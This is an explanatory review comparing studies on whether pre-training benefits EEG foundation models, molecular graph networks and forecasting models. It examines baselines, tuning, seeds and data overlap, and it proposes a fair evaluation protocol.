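Four networks gained a lot, and two gained little or nothing. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform benefit in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. Their project, EEG-Arena, comprises more than 20,000 evaluations, including a comparison of ten pre-trained networks with the same networks trained from scratch. The pre-trained versions of eight networks were ahead after the first epoch. After the last epoch, all ten were ahead, by an average of 8.2 points.

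Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) reported much less encouraging results in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned six networks on five datasets, with five random seeds each. Only 5 of the 30 average gains were more than twice their standard deviation across seeds.

Differences in training settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Širca and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models for at most 20 epochs with the settings each model's developers recommended, and used the same schedule to train from scratch. Jeon and colleagues gave the from-scratch networks a larger step size, because using the same step size for both leaves the from-scratch networks undertrained and exaggerates the benefit of pre-training.

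The studies also summarise their results differently. Chen and colleagues averaged over many tasks, while Jeon and colleagues judged each pairing of network and dataset separately. An average can be clearly positive even if few of the individual gains are distinguishable from noise.

The choice of task also matters. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) tested 23 frozen networks on 34 datasets. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels. The table shows scores for random weights, pre-trained weights and EEGNet, a small network trained from scratch with labels.

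| Task | Random weights | Pre-trained weights | EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of sleep | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Imagined movements | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Brief responses to an event, such as a flash | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Pre-training would therefore appear to help on a benchmark of mostly sleep recordings, but not on one of mostly imagined movements. Yet Jeon and colleagues found that, on sleep data, random weights matched or beat pre-trained ones for half of their models. They looked for the best layer of each network, whereas Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used the final output. An early layer of a random network may preserve much of the original signal, which would strengthen the random baseline.

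### A benefit that grew with the labels

Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the labelled training data. The average gain from pre-training at the final epoch rose from 0.4 points with 2% of the labels to 8.2 points with all of them. Every network benefited from pre-training when it had at least 25% of the labels.

If pre-training is a regulariser in the strict sense, its benefit should instead shrink as labelled examples are added. Paine and colleagues found this with the CIFAR-10 photographs.

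Chen and colleagues suggest that pre-trained features help only when there are enough labels to connect them to the task. This is possible, but if pre-training works by providing useful features, its benefit should normally also shrink as labels are added. Two other explanations seem at least as likely.

With 2% of the labels, both networks may do little better than guessing, so pre-training would make hardly any difference. If every run lasted the same number of epochs, these runs also made only a fiftieth as many updates as runs with all the labels.

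Alternatively, pre-training may help optimisation. Networks that get stuck when trained from scratch would make poor use of additional labels, while pre-trained ones would keep improving. Erhan and colleagues saw such a lasting benefit with 10 million digits, where pre-training also lowered training error. Comparing the training losses at each amount of data would show whether the same happened here.

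Another experiment by Chen and colleagues bears on the idea that pre-training regularises by keeping the weights close to their starting point. They pre-trained REVE-base on between 600 and 30,000 hours of recordings. With more pre-training data, performance after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 points when the training and test recordings came from the same people, and by 4.2 points when they came from different people. The weights also moved less during fine-tuning, relative to their size, but the network's final-layer outputs changed more. A small change in the weights therefore did not imply a small change in what the network computed.

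### Molecules

In chemistry, seemingly minor experimental choices can determine whether pre-training appears to help. In *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?*, Sun (2022) studied graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass information along the bonds. Most of the pre-training used two million unlabelled molecules. One task was to identify hidden atoms, and another was to predict the structure surrounding an atom.

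Sun then fine-tuned the networks to predict properties such as toxicity on five datasets. A "scaffold" split sorts molecules by their core structure, so that the test molecules differ as much as possible from the training ones. A "balanced" split adds randomness to the sorting, so several different splits are possible. The "rich" inputs add chemical descriptors calculated by standard software. The table gives the average AUC for networks trained from scratch, and then the gains from pre-training, in points.

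| Inputs | Split | From scratch | Hidden atoms | Surrounding structure | Surrounding structure, then labelled lab results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Scaffold | 68.7% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +3.4 |
| Rich | Scaffold | 71.8% | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Basic | Balanced | 76.7% | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Rich | Balanced | 78.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

Richer inputs raised the from-scratch score by 3.1 points on the scaffold split, more than either unsupervised pre-training task did. Changing the split changed that score by 6 to 8 points. Pre-training helped more reliably when it included labelled laboratory results, which are closely related to the properties in the final tests.

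The choice of step size could change the conclusion. Sun also found an advantage for unsupervised pre-training when using the default step size from earlier work. The advantage disappeared when Sun searched over seven step sizes for each starting point and averaged the results over three splits. Sun suspects that many earlier successes also resulted from the choice of step size.

These results are less conclusive than they may seem, because Sun called a gain insignificant if it was no larger than the standard deviation across three runs. On the balanced splits, this standard deviation includes differences between splits, which affect pre-trained and from-scratch networks alike. Comparing the two kinds of network within each split could have revealed smaller gains.

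A pre-training set about 500 times larger made little difference. Accuracy on the pre-training tasks passed 90% within the first 100,000 to 200,000 steps, before the network had seen all the new molecules once. Sun concludes that the tasks were too easy. A hidden atom has fewer than 100 candidates, and the number of bonds rules out most of them, whereas a language model must choose among tens of thousands of words.

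### Learning the wrong part of the signal

A network can also learn little about the labels from a hard pre-training task. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this by scrambling brain recordings. They broke each recording down into waves of different frequencies and, at each frequency, shifted the phase of every electrode's wave by the same random amount. This preserves the strength of each frequency and the relations between electrodes, but destroys the shape of the signal and the timing of events.

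Researchers pre-trained one copy of a small REVE network on real recordings and another on scrambled ones. Each copy had to fill in the 75% of the signal that was hidden. The researchers then froze both networks and tested them on real recordings. The average κ was 0.347 after pre-training on real data and 0.349 after scrambled data, compared with 0.146 for random weights. Pre-training on real recordings had therefore taught the network almost nothing useful beyond what the scrambling preserved.

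Training EEGNet with labels on scrambled recordings changed its scores on sleep, clinical diagnosis and responses to flickering lights by less than 0.03. But it lost most of its performance on imagined movements and did no better than guessing on brief responses to an event. Timing is essential to those tasks, and pre-training helped least on them.

When the researchers added labels to the pre-training task, the network learned to recognise the movements and brief responses it had missed before, with almost no loss in its ability to fill in gaps. When they removed the labels and continued pre-training on the same data, most of the improvement in recognition disappeared. So a network can lose features that a later task needs without getting worse at its pre-training task.

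Pre-training helped with sleep but not with imagined movements. This fits the counterexample from Ge and colleagues' theory, where unlabelled inputs contain no information about the rule that determines the labels. The result is hard to explain if pre-training is a general-purpose constraint, which should have helped with both.

### The same task in different architectures

The effect of a pre-training task also depends on the network trained on it. In *GSTBench*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained graph networks on about 100 million papers linked by citations. They then froze the networks and used them to classify items in other graphs, with five labelled examples per class. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines information from neighbouring items using fixed weights, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows average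 accuracy with random weights, and the change after pre-training, on the five graphs most like the pre-training data.

| Pre-training task | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.3% | 71.1% |
| Restoring hidden features of an item | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Rebuilding the graph from a compressed version | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Predicting whether two items are linked | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Matching two altered copies of the graph | +0.1 | −0.7 |
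| Matching items to a summary of the graph | −1.0 | +0.2 |

Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between random splits, so the differences in sign may be due to chance. The largest difference, on a graph of Wikipedia articles, is easier to interpret. Pre-training the networks to restore hidden features raised the GCN from 61.8% to 70.4% but the GAT only from 70.6% to 72.6%. Even without pre-training, the GAT was as good as the pre-trained GCN. Pre-training had mostly made up for a weakness in the GCN, so it had much less to add to the GAT. Pu and colleagues similarly found that which datasets benefited depended more on the network than on the pre-training task.

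A single component can also remove the information that a task needs. Jeon and colleagues built one of their six networks themselves. Its first layer was meant to pick out frequencies between 2 and 100 hertz, but a coding error made all 64 of its filters pass only frequencies below about 1 hertz. Imagined movements mainly affect the range from 8 to 30 hertz, which made up 14% of the signal's power before this layer and 0.6% after it. The pre-trained network's final layer scored 0.507 on imagined movements, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier that used only the strength of five frequency bands scored 0.741.

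The best time to stop pre-training this network also differed between datasets. On an Alzheimer's dataset, its advantage over random weights peaked after 25,000 pre-training steps. On two datasets of imagined movements, it peaked after 5,000 and 15,000 steps. A single released checkpoint therefore suits some datasets better than others.

### Little left to gain

Pre-training cannot help much if the inputs or the architecture already provide what the network would learn from it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave every classifier a set of standard measurements, such as the strength of each frequency, alongside the network's output. This reduced the average advantage of pre-trained over random weights from 0.070 to 0.002. The large gains on sleep and clinical tasks both shrank to less than 0.01, so most of the benefit of pre-training on those tasks came from information that a short calculation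 could provide. A few exceptions remained, including a gain of 0.066 for REVE on brief responses to events.

Sun's richer chemical inputs had a similar effect, and so did the inputs in Song and colleagues' graphs. Song and colleagues described each item with features from a pre-trained language model. Using these features, a graph network with random weights correctly classified about 74% of the papers in one citation dataset, so the language model's pre-training had already helped through the inputs.

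Gains can also be small on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. On imagined movements, pre-trained networks scored 0.10, while EEGNet scored 0.41.

### Baselines that barely trained

Some of the largest gains come from networks that failed when trained from scratch. In the comparison by Širca and colleagues, BrainOmni gained 24 points from pre-training. Trained from scratch, it scored exactly at chance on four of the five datasets (25% with four classes and 50% with two), so it had evidently learned nothing from them in the 20 epochs allowed. CBraMod trained well from scratch and gained only 1.2 points, nearly all of it on one dataset.

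A weak baseline inflates any gain, because the gain is the final score minus the baseline. NeuroRVQ's average gain in that study was 18.7 points. On recognising imagined movements, it scored 51% when trained from scratch, about the same as guessing, and 81% when fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026), the same network scored 65.1% from scratch on a memory task, slightly better than EEGNet, and pre-training added 4.7 points. The two results differ in task as well as in baseline quality.

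If the baseline without pre-training fails to train, this suggests that pre-training helps optimisation. The benefit is real under the chosen settings, but a smaller step size, a longer run or a gradual warm-up might achieve it without pre-training.

Poor fine-tuning settings can also hide a benefit of pre-training. MOMENT-Base had the best score with frozen weights in the muscle benchmark, at 52.2%, but fell to 46.8% when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights. The 10.5-point deficit against training from scratch may reflect an unsuitable fine-tuning procedure more than bad starting weights. Wu and colleagues say they aimed to compare networks under the same procedure, and they did not try to find the best result for each.

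Tuning does not explain every drop in performance. Jeon and colleagues found one case in which pre-training lowered the AUC by 0.29, and the drop persisted when they used the same step size for both networks.

### Frozen or fine-tuned

Experiments with frozen networks can show how useful the pre-trained features are, but not whether starting from pre-trained weights acts as a regulariser, because the frozen weights are not trained any further. The time-series result from Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim is therefore only about features. Their baseline was an untrained network, which is much easier to beat than one trained from scratch.

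Tests with frozen and fine-tuned networks can give different results. In *GSTBench*, the best pre-training task raised the frozen GCN's average accuracy by 3.1 points on the five related graphs. This benefit disappeared with fine-tuning, where the network scored 72.2% from random weights and 71.8% to 72.0% from pre-trained ones. On the muscle datasets, the network with the best frozen accuracy was also the best after fine-tuning in only one of 19 cases.

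For REVE-base, a network for brain recordings, the frozen test gave a good estimate of the benefit of pre-training after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised κ by 0.05 from pre-trained weights and by 0.06 from random ones, so the difference between them stayed about the same.

Results with frozen pre-trained weights also depend on how the experimenter reads the network's output. Širca and colleagues usually averaged NeuroRVQ's outputs over a recording, which gave about 51% on four tasks. Keeping the outputs separate raised the score to 72.5%. Two studies of the same weights could therefore reach different conclusions because they used different classifiers.

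### Familiar test data

Developers often pre-train on public data, which also make up most benchmarks, so a network may do well on a dataset because it has already trained on it. NeuroRVQ had the best average in Širca and colleagues' main comparison, but it had been pre-trained on data from two of the ten tasks. Chen and colleagues left such cases out of their overall comparisons.

Pre-trained models may keep their advantage even on new test data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested forecasting models on data recorded after every model's release. Pre-trained models ranked first on five of seven groups of series. A classical method ranked first on electricity data, and no method was clearly best on exchange rates.

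Pre-trained models had their largest advantage over classical methods in forecasting weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one, TimesFM, had 28% lower error than the best classical method. Wikipedia visits also make up most of TimesFM's pre-training data. To check whether this overlap explained the advantage, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the TimesFM models with another pre-trained family, Chronos, on the same series. TimesFM ranked an average of 0.53 places higher than Chronos on Wikipedia data and 0.09 places higher on other data.

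The compared models have different architectures, so TimesFM's design might suit Wikipedia visits. But if the cause is familiarity with similar data from pre-training, the benefit is useful knowledge, and it should be smaller on data unlike the pre-training set.

### Five seeds and thirty comparisons

Some gains fail to reappear because they were chance results. Five seeds are too few for a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on a single dataset to reach p < 0.05. Even if pre-training wins with all five, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. If it wins with all six of six seeds, the p-value is 0.031.

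Jeon and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, and counted a gain as clear only if it exceeded twice its standard deviation across the five seeds. Because an average of five runs is more precise than a single run, a gain of that size is about four standard errors from zero. This threshold is stricter than an ordinary t-test, in which a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations would be significant, so the 25 gains and losses that missed it may include some real effects.

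Running more seeds cannot make up for a shortage of test subjects. The Alzheimer's dataset in the same study has 159 test recordings, but they come from only four people. If one of them has unusual brain activity, it will affect the results from every seed in the same way.

Choosing results by their test score adds another source of error. When Jeon and colleagues picked the best layer of each frozen network by test score, the result was on average 0.034 higher than when they picked it by validation score, and up to 0.191 higher. The same bias raises peak accuracy, where the epoch is chosen by test score instead of the layer.

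### What a fair test would look like

A study that avoided these problems would go through the following steps:

1. Train the same network from pre-trained and from random weights, and also from weights pre-trained only on the target data, to separate the effect of extra data from that of the starting point. Fine-tune all the weights, and report any frozen results separately.
2. Choose the step size, augmentation and length of training separately for each starting point, using the same number of trials and only the validation set. Continue until the training losses have levelled off.
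3. Repeat the comparison with several amounts of labelled data. Measure training in updates instead of epochs.
4. Record training and test loss throughout each run, and report early-stopping, final-epoch and peak accuracy.
5. Put each person's recordings in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and exclude test data that appeared in pre-training.
6. Compare the starting points within each dataset and split, average over at least six seeds, and correct for the number of tests.

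The report should give the average gain with a confidence interval, as well as the p-value, and state in advance which differences are too small to matter. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues set this margin at 0.02 in κ and could therefore conclude that the remaining benefit was negligible in all five of their main groups of tasks.

The number of datasets limits what such a study can detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true average gain of d points at the usual 5% threshold, it needs about

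n = (2.8 · s / d)²

datasets, where s is the standard deviation of the gains across datasets. For MOMENT-Small, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 5.5 points over 26 datasets, which implies that s is about 8.7. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would then take about 95 datasets, more than three times as many as the UEA archive contains.

Tuning with two starting points, seven step sizes and four amounts of data takes 56 runs per dataset. Running the final comparison with six seeds adds another 48. For 95 datasets, that is nearly 10,000 runs for a single network. Pu and colleagues made more runs than that with their three small networks, so a test on this scale is feasible for networks of that size but would be very expensive for the largest foundation models.
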